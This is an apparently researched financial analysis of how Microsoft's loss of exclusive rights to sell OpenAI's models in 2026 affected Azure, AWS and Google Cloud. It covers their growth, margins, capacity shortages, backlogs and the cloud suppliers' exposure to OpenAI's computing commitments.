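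That last argument shows why Google Cloud might not suffer, but Gemini could still lose sales. Google presumably keeps less of each dollar when it sells a competitor's model. The companies haven't disclosed how they split the money, so this example uses invented numbers. Say Google makes a profit of $50 on every $100 of Gemini sales, and $20 on every $100 of sales of OpenAI's models after paying OpenAI and covering its own costs. It would gain $20 when a customer moves $100 of spending on OpenAI's models from Azure, but lose $30 when a customer moves $100 from Gemini to GPT. Its total profit would rise as long as less than 40% of its OpenAI sales replaced Gemini sales.

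If Google's profit on OpenAI's models were $10 instead, the limit would be 20%, and at $30 it would be 60%. If each $100 of new business also brought in $10 of profit from storage and databases, the limit in the base case would rise from 40% to 50%.

Only customers who would otherwise have stayed with Gemini should count as losses. By October anyone could buy GPT-6 from OpenAI or AWS, so a customer who wanted to leave Gemini could do so whatever Google decided. If that customer now buys GPT-6 on Google Cloud, Google earns $20 instead of nothing and probably keeps the customer's data too. Fried similarly said the deal could win Google business that might otherwise go to another cloud.

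Spending commitments make this less comfortable for Google. Customers who hadn't yet met their minimum spend at Google had a good reason to stay with Gemini and were the most likely to do so. Google has now made it easiest for them to leave, because they can switch to GPT-6 without increasing their bill.

Those customers may also become more likely to leave Google altogether. A company that builds its software around Gemini can't move that software to Azure or AWS, because neither sells Gemini. If it switches to GPT-6, which all three clouds sell, it has one less reason to stay with Google. This seems a more serious risk than the smaller profit on each sale, though it would take years to show up.

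Gemini may have few business customers to lose to OpenAI models sold by Google. According to ifeng, data from Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, show that most business spending on AI goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, though some IT departments have built Gemini into their systems. The data cover only Ramp's customers and may miss some of what large companies pay through cloud contracts, so they probably understate Gemini's share. But if OpenAI and Anthropic are that far ahead, most of Google's new sales of OpenAI models would replace something other than Gemini.

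Some sales of OpenAI's models would replace sales of Claude. This would make less difference to Google Cloud, which earns a share of the revenue either way. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose a little on that stake.

The agreement looks good for Google Cloud over the next year or two but riskier for Gemini after that. Alphabet's share price is unlikely to show which effect investors thought was larger, because a preview with almost no revenue gave them little to value and all three cloud companies were due to report quarterly results the following week.

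### Competing on data, governance and cost

Leone also told Axios that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage should go to "whoever does the best job with a company's data, governance, and costs". If that is right, the exclusivity Microsoft gave up in April would have lost its value anyway.

Not every cloud offers all the top models yet, though. Google says it is the only hyperscaler that offers Gemini, Claude and GPT. In 2023, Microsoft and Google each had a leading model family that the other couldn't sell. Now only Google does, and its position is more secure than Microsoft's was because it owns Gemini and can keep it off other clouds without relying on a contract with another company.

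Google is competing on governance, which means controlling what AI systems may do and recording what they did. On October 26, its tool for checking agents' actions against a company's policies began covering agents that use other makers' models, including those that use OpenAI's standard API. On November 11, Google began a limited preview of a service that gives agents an identity, enforces access rules and keeps logs, even when the agents run on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The service is free during the preview.

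These products support Leone's prediction, but they also make it easier to use several clouds at once. A company that can supervise its AWS agents with Google's tools has less need to move them to Google. Google's controls were less complete for OpenAI's models than for others. A tool for logging every request, which became generally available on October 30, supports Gemini and Claude, but its release note lists no OpenAI models.

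Owning a model still helps a cloud compete on price. Since November 16 Google has charged half price for requests that can wait, usually up to 24 hours, but the discount applies only to Gemini models. Google can lower Gemini's price whenever it likes, while a similar discount on GPT-6 would come out of Google's cut of the revenue unless OpenAI agreed to share the loss. If clouds compete harder on price, they will have more reason to promote their own models.

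Customers can save money by using several models for one job. Pogorelec gives the example of a customer-service assistant that uses a cheap model to sort messages and a more capable one to investigate complicated complaints. Shub Bhowmick, who runs the consultancy Tredence, told Haranas that developers want such combinations and that the hyperscalers will provide them. Tredence is a partner of both OpenAI and Google Cloud, so Bhowmick has a commercial interest in the idea. But a marketplace with one bill and one set of access rules does make it easier to combine models.

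The clouds are less certain to remain in charge of customers' data. On October 22, one day after the OpenAI announcement, Anthropic began general sales of a second version of Claude on Google Cloud, with all the features of Anthropic's own API. Customers sign in with their Google account details, pay through Google and can use their committed spend, but Anthropic runs the service and processes the data. Customers who choose this version therefore have to judge Anthropic's handling of their data rather than Google's. OpenAI's models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but according to Digital Matters, neither company has said who operates the service from day to day.

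## What three quarters of cloud results showed

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all published quarterly results on the evening of April 29, 2026, two days after Microsoft gave up its sales exclusivity. The results covered January to March, so the amended agreement could not have affected them, but they are a baseline for the next two quarters. Azure's growth sped up in both of those quarters, which is evidence against the view that Azure would suffer quickly. Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity weakens that evidence, because the company could sell nearly all the capacity it had throughout the period.

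### The April 29 calls

Kirk Materne of Evercore used the sixth of seven questions on Microsoft's call to ask whether the new OpenAI agreement should change anything in analysts' financial models, and what else they should take from it (Microsoft, 2026). Evercore had previously called the effect on Azure's economics unclear.

Nadella answered first. He said Microsoft has OpenAI's leading models "royalty free", with full rights to the technology until 2032, and plans to exploit them. He also said OpenAI is a large customer that buys ordinary computing from Azure as well as AI chips. He mentioned Microsoft's equity stake in one short sentence.

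Hood said the revenue share would run through 2030 and called its predictability "a real positive for us". She also linked the phrase "royalty free" to the end of Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI.

Materne had asked for something to put in a financial model but got no dollar figures. Neither executive gave the revenue-share percentage, the amount Microsoft had been paying OpenAI, or an estimate of how many sales might move to other clouds. They also didn't mention the exclusivity or the cap, which limits the payments Hood was praising. Nadella came closest to addressing the exclusivity when he said that customers now expected a wider range of models and that the partnership had evolved for that reason.

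Hood's forecast for the June quarter is more informative than either answer. She expected Azure to grow 39% to 40% in constant currency, after 39% in the March quarter. If she expected Azure to lose sales to AWS that quarter, the loss was too small to pull the forecast below March's growth rate.

In its results, Amazon (2026) listed GPT-5.4 as in limited preview on Bedrock and GPT-5.5 as "coming soon", which supports Garman's account of the launch over OpenAI's. It also said OpenAI's use of 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity would begin ramping up in 2027, so that contract can't explain much of AWS's growth in 2026.

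### Spending plans and the share price

Microsoft closed at $407.78 on April 30, the day after the results. It had been trading at about $423, judging by the gap Barchart reported between the share price and analysts' average target. The fall of nearly 4% took about $115 billion off the company's market value, more than the $95 billion it had briefly lost to early selling on Monday.

Capital expenditure is the most likely reason. Microsoft had beaten its own expectations for revenue, operating income and earnings per share, and the OpenAI terms had been public for three days. The big new number was Hood's plan to spend roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, including about $25 billion for higher component prices. Microsoft had spent $31.9 billion in the March quarter and expected to spend over $40 billion in the June quarter. Karl Keirstead of UBS pointed out on the call that this left nearly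 $120 billion for the second half. Moerdler then said that investors were "a bit nervous" about the gap between spending growth and revenue growth.

Hood's forecast of lower Windows sales and cloud margins could also have contributed to the drop. But neither executive gave any bad news about OpenAI that evening, so it is hard to see how the amended agreement could account for much of it.

The next two sets of results fit this explanation. On July 29 the shares rose 9%, which SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) attributed to Azure's growth and steady capital expenditure. On October 28 they rose about 4% in after-hours trading (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion that quarter after forecasting more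 than $50 billion. Azure also beat its forecast both times, so the price moves alone don't show how much of the relief was about spending.

Investors may also have given Microsoft too much credit for restraint, because neither of its cuts to forecast capital expenditure for calendar 2026 meant that it wanted fewer chips. In July it lowered the forecast by $15 billion from April's figure, to $175 billion, but Hood said the underlying investment plan had not changed. Microsoft had started to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which under accounting rules moves many future leases into a category that capital expenditure excludes. In October it lowered the forecast again, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity that it had arranged to lease.

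### Growth before and after the change

The table shows growth at Azure and AWS alongside the dates when AWS could sell OpenAI's models. All quarterly rates are year over year.

| Quarter ending | Azure growth | AWS growth | AWS revenue | OpenAI's main models on AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 31 (baseline) | 40% | 28% | $37.6 billion | Not on sale |
| June 30 | 43% | 37% | $42.2 billion | Limited preview from April 28, general sale from June 1 |
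| September 30 | 48% | 39% | $46 billion | On general sale throughout |

The AWS figures for June come from Amazon (2026), and Azure's September figure comes from Microsoft's earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. The September quarter is the only one in which AWS sold OpenAI's models to all its customers for the whole quarter, so these results cover only one full quarter of real competition.

Azure is growing faster in percentage terms, but AWS is larger and added more revenue. In October, Microsoft gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time. Wheatley reported the figure as $33.17 billion, above the $32.32 billion analysts expected. At 48% growth, Azure's revenue rose by about $10.8 billion in a year, compared with about $13 billion for AWS.

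If customers had left Azure for AWS in large numbers, Azure's lead in growth rate should have shrunk. It did at first, from 12 percentage points in the March quarter to about 6 in the June quarter, but OpenAI's models can't have caused much of that. AWS's growth rate rose by almost 9 points in the June quarter, adding about $2.7 billion in revenue, and the models were on general sale there for only the last month. OpenAI's entire revenue that spring was reportedly about $2 billion a month. In the September quarter, when AWS had the models throughout, Azure's lead widened again to about 9 points.

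Bedrock was also growing very fast before it had OpenAI's main models. Amazon said customers' spending on it rose 170% from the December quarter to the March quarter. For the June quarter, Amazon said only that customers had spent more than in all earlier quarters combined. Spending in the December quarter was 37% of the March quarter's, so spending in the June quarter must have been at least 37% above March's. The increase could be far higher, so there's no way to tell whether Bedrock grew faster with OpenAI's models than without them.

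By October, Google Cloud was growing faster than either rival, even though its customers could not yet use OpenAI's proprietary models in live products through its marketplace. Evidently, a cloud company didn't need those models to grow quickly in 2026.

### Microsoft's forecasts and margins

Azure also beat Microsoft's own forecasts, which reflect information outsiders don't have, such as chip delivery dates. The next table shows Azure's growth in constant currency, the basis Hood uses for her forecasts. It also shows the gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and the online versions of Office. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service.

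| Quarter ending | Azure forecast | Azure result | Cloud margin forecast | Cloud margin result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 30 | 39–40% | 43% | About 64% | 65% |
| September 30 | About 45% | 48% | About the same as June | 66% |
| December 31 | 49–50% | Not yet reported | About 65% | Not yet reported |

In the March quarter Azure grew 39% in constant currency and the cloud margin was 66%, both better than Microsoft had expected. Microsoft reorganised its reporting in September. In July, Hood had included GitHub Copilot, the company's assistant for programmers, in her explanation of Azure's growth, but on the October call she discussed it as part of the Microsoft 365 business. The September quarter's 48% may therefore cover a slightly different set of products from the 43% and the forecast of 45%.

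Microsoft Cloud's margin barely moved, which is mildly reassuring for Microsoft. A price war over OpenAI's models would have lowered it, while the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI should have raised it. The leaked figures suggest those payments were about $200 million a quarter in early 2025. If Azure's sales of the models have quadrupled since then, the payments would now be about $800 million a quarter. Microsoft Cloud's revenue was $63.9 billion in the September quarter, so ending the payments would add between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points to its margin, if Microsoft counted them as a direct cost.

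Hood never cited the end of the payments as a reason margins beat her forecasts. In July, Microsoft (2026) attributed the cloud margin's year-on-year decline to Azure's growing share of sales and investment in AI, partly offset by efficiency gains in Azure and Office. When Hood forecast a 64% margin in April, she already knew the payments had ended, so she expected other costs to outweigh the saving.

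AWS reports operating income, which also subtracts costs such as research and sales staff, so its margins are not comparable with Microsoft's. Its operating margin was 38% in the March quarter, slightly lower than a year earlier, and 39% in the June quarter, up from 33%. Brent Thill of Jefferies remarked on the April call that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all showing higher margins that night. Company-wide margins had risen at Microsoft and Amazon, but their cloud margins were lower than a year before.

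None of these margins yet reflects the full cost of the spending boom. A company that buys a server for $60,000 and expects it to last six years records only $10,000 of the cost each year. The spending appears sooner in Amazon's cash flow. In the year to June, Amazon spent $7.6 billion more on property and equipment than its operations generated in cash.

### Growth in a cloud that is short of chips

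Azure's growth proves little about the exclusivity, mainly because customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply. Suppose Azure has enough chips for 100 units of work, and customers want 120. If customers who want 10 of those units leave for AWS, the rest still want 110, so Azure still sells 100 and its revenue doesn't change. Its sales would fall only if it lost more than 20 units of demand.

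But if Microsoft installs chips for another 8 units, its sales go up by 8 whether or not any customers have left. In these conditions, Azure's growth rate mostly measures how quickly Microsoft can get chips working.

Microsoft's explanations of its results fit this description well. A large data centre in Wisconsin opened in April, six weeks early, and Nadella said this let the company start recognising revenue sooner. Over the fiscal year, Microsoft cut the time between receiving new AI chips and putting them to work by nearly 50% in its largest regions. Hood said in July that the additional capacity "was quickly monetized". When Thill asked what was driving the acceleration, Hood talked about getting more out of existing chips and installing new ones sooner, and did not mention winning customers from rivals.

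October was much the same. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hood explained that engineers had found underused processors and made them available to customers. They had also freed up AI chips, which let Microsoft give Foundry more capacity. Azure would presumably have grown even faster if the leased capacity had arrived on time.

The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. In October 2025 its executives did not expect it to ease until after June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). By April 2026 they expected it to last at least through the end of the year. In October 2026 Hood said demand still exceeded supply and that some leased AI chips would not arrive until the first half of 2027. Investors may not be able to tell what the exclusivity was worth until Microsoft has spare chips.

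The loss of exclusivity can still hurt Azure, because the capacity shortage only postpones the effect on revenue. In the example, Azure lost customers who would have been valuable once the shortage ended, and perhaps their storage and database business too. The shortage may also have pushed some customers towards AWS, since a company that can't get enough capacity from Azure can now find the same models there.

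### Other influences on Azure's growth

On June 1, Microsoft began charging for GitHub Copilot by usage, and AWS made OpenAI's models generally available. Any sales Azure lost to AWS in June would therefore have coincided with a new source of revenue. Hood said GitHub Copilot consumption was stronger than expected after the switch. Nadella said Copilot revenue "accelerated over 60%" from the previous quarter, which probably means it grew by that much. Microsoft did not say how much this added to Azure's growth.

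OpenAI's own computing bill probably has a larger influence. When OpenAI rents Azure's chips to run ChatGPT, Microsoft counts the rent as Azure revenue, although it doesn't reflect how well Azure sells OpenAI's models to other businesses. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft made $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter. The average for the previous four quarters was about $6 billion.

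Microsoft doesn't say how much of the $10 billion is for computing, so the figures below are hypothetical. If OpenAI's computing accounted for $8 billion of Azure's revenue in the September quarter, up from $4 billion a year earlier, other customers' spending on Azure would have risen 37%, from $18.4 billion to $25.2 billion. That is still fast growth, but it is 11 points below the reported 48%. The doubling of OpenAI's spending would have hidden a considerable slowdown among other customers.

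It can also hide customers moving between sellers. If a company stops using GPT-5.5 through Foundry and buys it directly from OpenAI, Azure loses a sale. But OpenAI may well run the company's requests on Azure, and Microsoft would then get some of the money back as rent. Azure loses the whole sale only if the work moves to another provider's chips, as it does on Bedrock.

Customers are also slow to change clouds. The contracts in Microsoft's backlog have an average duration of 2.3 years, so many customers who committed to Azure before April will not have had to reconsider by December. Asked in October about business from large companies, Nadella described their adoption of AI as "a decade-long thing" rather than something to judge from quarter to quarter. The same caution applies to judging how many will change clouds.

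New commitments should change before revenue does, and the early evidence from them favours Microsoft. Excluding OpenAI, Microsoft's commercial bookings (the value of contracts signed or renewed in the quarter) grew 7% in the March quarter and 18% in the June quarter. But bookings cover Office and other software as well as Azure, and in October Microsoft gave only a total that included OpenAI. That total fell 12% because the year-earlier quarter had included very large Azure commitments.

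### How small a loss would be visible

Even without the shortage, a moderate loss of sales would be hard to see in Azure's results. Azure's revenue was about $22.4 billion in the September quarter of 2025, so losing about $224 million in sales in the same quarter of 2026 would lower its growth rate by only one percentage point.

The leaked figures suggest that Azure and Bing were selling about $1 billion of OpenAI's models a quarter in early 2025. If that business had stayed the same size, losing a tenth of it would lower Azure's growth rate by less than half a percentage point. If it had quadrupled first, losing a tenth would lower growth by about 1.8 points. Azure's growth beat Hood's forecasts by at least 3 points in the June quarter and about 3 in the September quarter. Her forecasts were off by more than the effect analysts are looking for, even though she knows far more about Azure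 than any outside analyst.

A much larger loss should be visible in Azure's growth. If Azure had been selling $4 billion of OpenAI's models a quarter and had lost half of that without replacing it, its growth would have dropped by about 9 points. The results so far make a loss that large unlikely.

Foundry's sales are better evidence because Foundry is the part of Azure that resells models. Its revenue more than doubled from a year earlier in the June quarter and more than tripled in the September quarter. Nadella said Azure's OpenAI service had "directly benefited" from big advances in OpenAI's models. Foundry has grown faster since the exclusivity ended, and most of the damage predicted in April has not happened yet.

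But Foundry also sells models from Anthropic and others, and Microsoft was giving Foundry a larger share of scarce chips. Azure's sales of OpenAI's models could also grow rapidly while its share of the market fell. If Azure sold $1 billion of these models when businesses were buying $3 billion from all sellers, and a year later sold $3 billion out of $12 billion, its sales would have tripled while its share fell from 33% to 25%.

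There is no sign of a price war, which looked like a bigger threat to Azure than departing customers. Hood said that Azure earned more per token in the September quarter than she had expected, and she linked this to high-quality models with good margins. Customers may have been choosing more expensive models, so this doesn't prove that Azure charged any particular customer as much as before for the same model. But a price war probably won't start while every large cloud is short of chips.

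### Model choice and Microsoft's own models

With the exclusivity gone, Microsoft emphasises how many models it sells. Nadella said in April that Azure had the broadest selection of any hyperscaler, and by July its catalogue had more than 11,000 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

Before the amended agreement, Microsoft was already preparing for customers who didn't want to depend on OpenAI, and this may have made the exclusivity easier to give up. The number of customers who had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Foundry doubled in the March quarter, from the roughly 1,500 Nadella had reported in January to about 3,000. By then, more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model of any kind.

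Hood said in July that Azure's chips can run almost any model, so Microsoft can earn money from them whichever model a customer picks. This protects Azure if Anthropic or an open-weight model overtakes OpenAI. It offers less protection against AWS, which Amazon also says has the best selection of leading models, or Google, which has Gemini as well. Having 11,000 models to choose from makes little difference to a customer who wants one of the best five.

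Microsoft's own models, called MAI, give it a different kind of protection, because no partner can renegotiate its right to sell them. In April it had two new ones to show investors, for transcribing speech and generating images. By July it had announced more than a dozen others, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

Most of Microsoft's claims for these models are about cost. Nadella said in July that MAI-Code-1-Flash matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost, and that using MAI models had cut the cost of AI chips by 89% in one of its business programs. For finding security flaws, Microsoft combined a small MAI model, which did 90% of the tasks, with a larger model from another company. Nadella said the combination beat Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost.

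Microsoft made these measurements itself, on tasks it selected, and the security result still depends on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for the hardest tenth of the work. The goal Nadella set out for MAI in October was to match leading models within three to six months of their release, for a fraction of the training cost. Microsoft isn't trying to overtake OpenAI. Customers who want the best model on the day it comes out will still need OpenAI or Anthropic, and they can buy both on AWS.

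MAI should help Microsoft's costs more than its ability to attract customers. Every Copilot request that a cheap model can handle frees up chips, which matters a great deal while Azure has to turn work away. Microsoft also designs its products so that it can replace one model with another. Nadella called every model "substitutable" and argued that this protects customers if a model becomes unavailable. Being able to switch also strengthens Microsoft's position in any future negotiation with OpenAI, whose models it could replace for routine work.

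Azure did better than expected in the September quarter partly because customers were using expensive models, and Nadella singled out OpenAI's Astra for praise. But if MAI succeeds in moving customers to cheaper models, Azure will earn less per token. Microsoft could still make more money if customers use many more tokens, or if it makes a larger profit on its own models than on OpenAI's, but it has not published its margin on either.

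Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs pointed out in October that OpenAI still provided 11% of Microsoft's revenue, while MAI was meant to be only a few months behind. Nadella expected that customers might start with a frontier model, switch to an open-weight or MAI model to save money, and return when the next frontier model came out. If customers behave like that, a cloud benefits from offering all of these models, but customers who keep switching models will also find it easier to switch clouds.

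### The figures that would settle the question

Microsoft would need to separate what it earns by reselling OpenAI's models from what OpenAI pays it. So far it has published only the total it receives from OpenAI. It includes sales of OpenAI's models to other businesses in Azure's revenue without listing them separately.

By October 2025, Microsoft had stopped reporting how many percentage points AI contributed to Azure's growth, as Directions on Microsoft noted. In April 2026 it said that its AI business had reached an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123%. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* pointed out that Microsoft had published such a total only twice and did not update it with the June results. Reporting Azure's revenue in dollars is an improvement because it lets outsiders work out what a percentage point of growth is worth, but they still can't tell how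 many of those points came from reselling OpenAI's models.

Quarterly sales of OpenAI's models on Azure, starting before April 2026, would show whether that business had slowed. To find out why, investors would also need the sales on Bedrock and through OpenAI's own API. If Azure's share of the total held steady through the September quarter, the exclusivity probably had little effect by the time it ended. If its share fell sharply while AWS's rose, Azure was losing customers and the shortage was hiding the loss.

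Even that comparison would miss customers who stayed with Azure because it lowered their prices. To show this effect, Microsoft would have to publish its average price for the same model over time and the share of large customers who renew. Cloud companies rarely publish either. OpenAI knows what it earns through each seller, so if it goes public, its prospectus could be the first document to show how its sales are divided between Azure, AWS and its own API.

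## How dependence on OpenAI came to be seen as a risk

Cloud companies also rent OpenAI very large amounts of computing power, which is separate business from selling its models. After April, investors repeatedly questioned whether a provider should want so much business from one customer that was still losing money.

Concern about dependence on OpenAI predated the amended agreement. Asked in October 2025 how concentrated Microsoft's backlog was, Hood replied that it covered customers of all sizes, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A month later, Justin Post of Bank of America described an "OpenAI dilemma" for the big technology companies, because OpenAI was a valuable customer but also a possible rival for advertising and online shopping revenue (his note is summarised in *BofA Securities examines 'OpenAI dilemma' for hyperscalers*, 2025). In January 2026, Hood disclosed that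 OpenAI made up about 45% of Microsoft's backlog.

### Microsoft's backlog after April

| Date in 2026 | Backlog | Growth in a year | Growth excluding OpenAI | Due within 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 31 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% | About 25% |
| June 30 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% | About 30% |
| September 30 | $677 billion | 73% | Not in the headline results | About 30% |

The March and June figures come from Microsoft's April and July calls. The September backlog figure comes from Microsoft's October release, and the portion due within a year comes from *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of that quarter's results and call.

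OpenAI's 45% share of the backlog was probably falling, according to a rough estimate from these growth rates. Hood's January figures imply that OpenAI accounted for about $29 billion of the backlog at the end of 2024. The total grew 84% in the year to June 2026, so it was about $368 billion in June 2025. If $29 billion of that was still OpenAI's, other customers had $339 billion, which grew 25% to $424 billion. That leaves $254 billion for OpenAI, or 37% of the June 2026 backlog. The same method gives 43% for March. The estimate could easily be off by a few points. For example, if OpenAI's part in June 2025 was $40 billion, its share a year later would be 39%.

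In July, Hood made two statements that seemed designed to calm investors. The first was that customers other than "frontier model companies" had supplied all of the backlog's growth since March. The backlog grew by $51 billion that quarter, so those customers must have added at least that much. This measure is stricter than growth excluding OpenAI, because it presumably leaves out Anthropic too. Microsoft therefore didn't need the AI labs to grow its backlog, though this growth didn't reduce OpenAI's existing commitment.

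She also said that nearly 90% of the fiscal year's cloud revenue came from customers outside those companies. Cloud revenue, which includes the online versions of Office, was $214 billion, so the labs accounted for a little over $21 billion. If they spent nearly all of that on Azure, which had revenue of just over $100 billion, they accounted for more than a fifth of Azure's revenue.

The 90% figure was also becoming outdated by October. Microsoft made $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter. If all of that counted as cloud revenue, it would be about 16% of the quarter's cloud total.

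The backlog shrank by $1 billion in the September quarter, even though AlphaSense's summary mentions a large new Azure commitment. A backlog falls whenever the company delivers what it has sold. With 30% of the $678 billion due within a year, Microsoft was delivering roughly $50 billion of it a quarter, so it needed about that much in new contracts to keep the backlog from shrinking.

The next annual growth figure will look much worse because the December 2025 backlog included OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, while the September one didn't. If the backlog stays at $677 billion, its annual growth will drop from 73% to 8% without Microsoft losing any customers.

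### What a supplier loses when a customer cannot pay

If OpenAI failed to meet its $250 billion commitment, Microsoft's loss would depend on how much computing capacity it had already built and what else it could use that capacity for. Most of the capacity doesn't exist yet, so Microsoft has less than $250 billion at risk.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for property and power infrastructure. The table assumes that a cloud company builds one for a customer that has promised to pay $2.5 billion a year for six years, and that running it costs $0.5 billion a year. It ignores interest and the building's value at the end.

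| When the customer stops paying | What happens to the campus | Supplier's result over six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | The customer uses it throughout | $3.8 billion profit |
| After two years | A new customer pays the same price | $3.8 billion profit |
| After two years | A new customer pays 60% of the price | $0.2 billion loss |
| After two years | It stands idle | $4.2 billion loss |
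| Before the supplier orders the equipment | The building waits for another customer | Up to $2.7 billion tied up |

In July Moerdler asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much. Hood said chips are the largest cost and have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft can slow its purchases if demand changes. It can also delay construction, or finish a building and fill it gradually. Nadella said people in the industry were reading a book about 1873, the year a US railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that the answer was to "run an efficient railroad".

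Hood's answer is convincing for equipment that Microsoft hasn't ordered, but less so for chips already in its data centres, which lose value much faster than buildings. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. Microsoft also leases capacity from other companies, and would presumably owe that rent even if OpenAI stopped paying.

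If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft could use the spare chips for Copilot or rent them to somebody else. How well this worked would depend on why OpenAI couldn't pay. If it had lost its customers to Anthropic, then Anthropic would need more computing power and would probably take the chips. If businesses were spending less on AI in general, or investors had stopped funding it, other labs would be cutting back at the same time and the chips might sit idle.

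In 2026 the first case was much closer to reality. Hood told Moerdler that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment", and a supplier in that position could replace a customer within weeks. But OpenAI's commitments run for years, and the shortage may end before they do.

### Which suppliers are most exposed

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Total backlog | OpenAI's rough share | Cash flow after investment |
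| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | $677 billion (September 30) | 37% (June estimate) | $18.6 billion in the September quarter |
| Amazon | $138 billion | – | 16% (older estimate) | −$7.6 billion in the year to June |
| Oracle | $300 billion | $638 billion (May 31) | Up to 47% | −$23.7 billion, probably for the year to May |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | About $104 billion (June 30) | Up to 22% | −$5.7 billion in the June quarter |

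The Oracle and CoreWeave backlogs and cash flows come from Bao and Zhang (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They give Oracle's cash flow and its capital expenditure of $55.7 billion as quarterly figures, but both appear to be annual totals, since Oracle expected to spend about $70 billion in the whole of the following fiscal year.

Amazon's 16% is a Jefferies estimate, as are Microsoft's 39% and Oracle's 58%. Aigazine relayed all three from the Financial Times. They probably date from late 2025, because adding OpenAI's $250 billion to Microsoft's backlog at the time, $392 billion, makes OpenAI 39% of the total. If so, they predate the extra $100 billion that OpenAI promised Amazon in February, and Amazon's percentage is likely higher now.

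Amazon depends on Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The two labs have promised it $248 billion, according to AIStockWire's tally of signed computing contracts, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Microsoft's total from the two is about $300 billion. A cloud company can't easily reduce its exposure to OpenAI by signing another very large AI customer, because Anthropic is essentially the only other one.

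AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, based on Anthropic's share-offering documents. Most of OpenAI's commitments have no disclosed cancellation terms, so investors don't know how much of its $730 billion it could cancel. Even a non-cancelable contract depends on the customer's ability to pay.

Oracle looks the most exposed of the three large companies. OpenAI may account for nearly half of its backlog, and Oracle was planning to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders to pay for construction, while Microsoft still had cash left over after its capital spending. But $75 billion of Oracle's backlog involves customers who pay in advance or bring their own chips, so Oracle has to finance less itself.

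CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than Oracle does, but it has less room for mistakes. It funds its expansion with debt, customer prepayments and new shares. Firms like it also often take on costs that outlast their customer contracts. In comments published by the law firm Haynes and Boone (2026), a different Moerdler said such firms were signing 15-year data-centre leases while their customers committed for three years at most, and sometimes by the hour. CoreWeave's largest customer contracts may well run longer than three years.

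The same lawyer pointed out that many of these firms' biggest customers are hyperscalers that need temporary capacity while they build their own. So some of the flexibility Hood described shifts risk to smaller suppliers. If demand weakened, Microsoft could let a lease expire and move the work to its own chips, leaving the supplier with an empty data centre.

### Moerdler's November estimate

On November 9 two news sites reported Moerdler's answer to the question he had asked Hood. He saw limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thought specialised computing firms could face more pressure once the shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing and on customers continuing to lease.

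Yang Liang (2026) reported on the Chinese technology site DoNews that Moerdler had added up OpenAI's disclosed computing agreements and estimated that they would cost it $614 billion through 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. The estimate assumes that every project goes ahead on schedule. OpenAI's bills grow as suppliers deliver capacity, so if a data centre opens late, the payments for it are delayed too.

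Neither site said what prompted the analysis, but it was most likely alarm over OpenAI's own forecasts, since Moerdler compared his total with the $750 billion that the Wall Street Journal had reported. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the forecast had been $600 billion until July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from that month that put it at $856 billion. The timing also suggests that Bernstein's clients were nervous, because AI shares had fallen sharply four days earlier.

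Moerdler's total helps distinguish what OpenAI has contracted to buy from what it hopes to buy. If both figures are right and cover the same kind of spending, OpenAI could cut $242 billion from its $856 billion plan without breaking a contract. Such a cut would leave existing suppliers' contracts intact but disappoint chipmakers and builders counting on the full plan.

His numbers also show why the qualification "near-term" matters. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in September, according to Jung Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. The 2031 peak is 3.7 times that. OpenAI can pay its current bills from sales and money it has already raised, but it can pay the later ones only if it keeps growing very quickly.

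### The autumn fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq reached a record close on October 6. By October 30 it had fallen 7.8%, and Alphabet had lost 12% in a single day after reporting results (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). On November 5 the index fell another 5.5%, to about 12% below its record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

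Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November 5 drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. These worries have little to do with which clouds can sell OpenAI's models. The April terms had been public for six months, and the cloud companies had reported faster growth since then.

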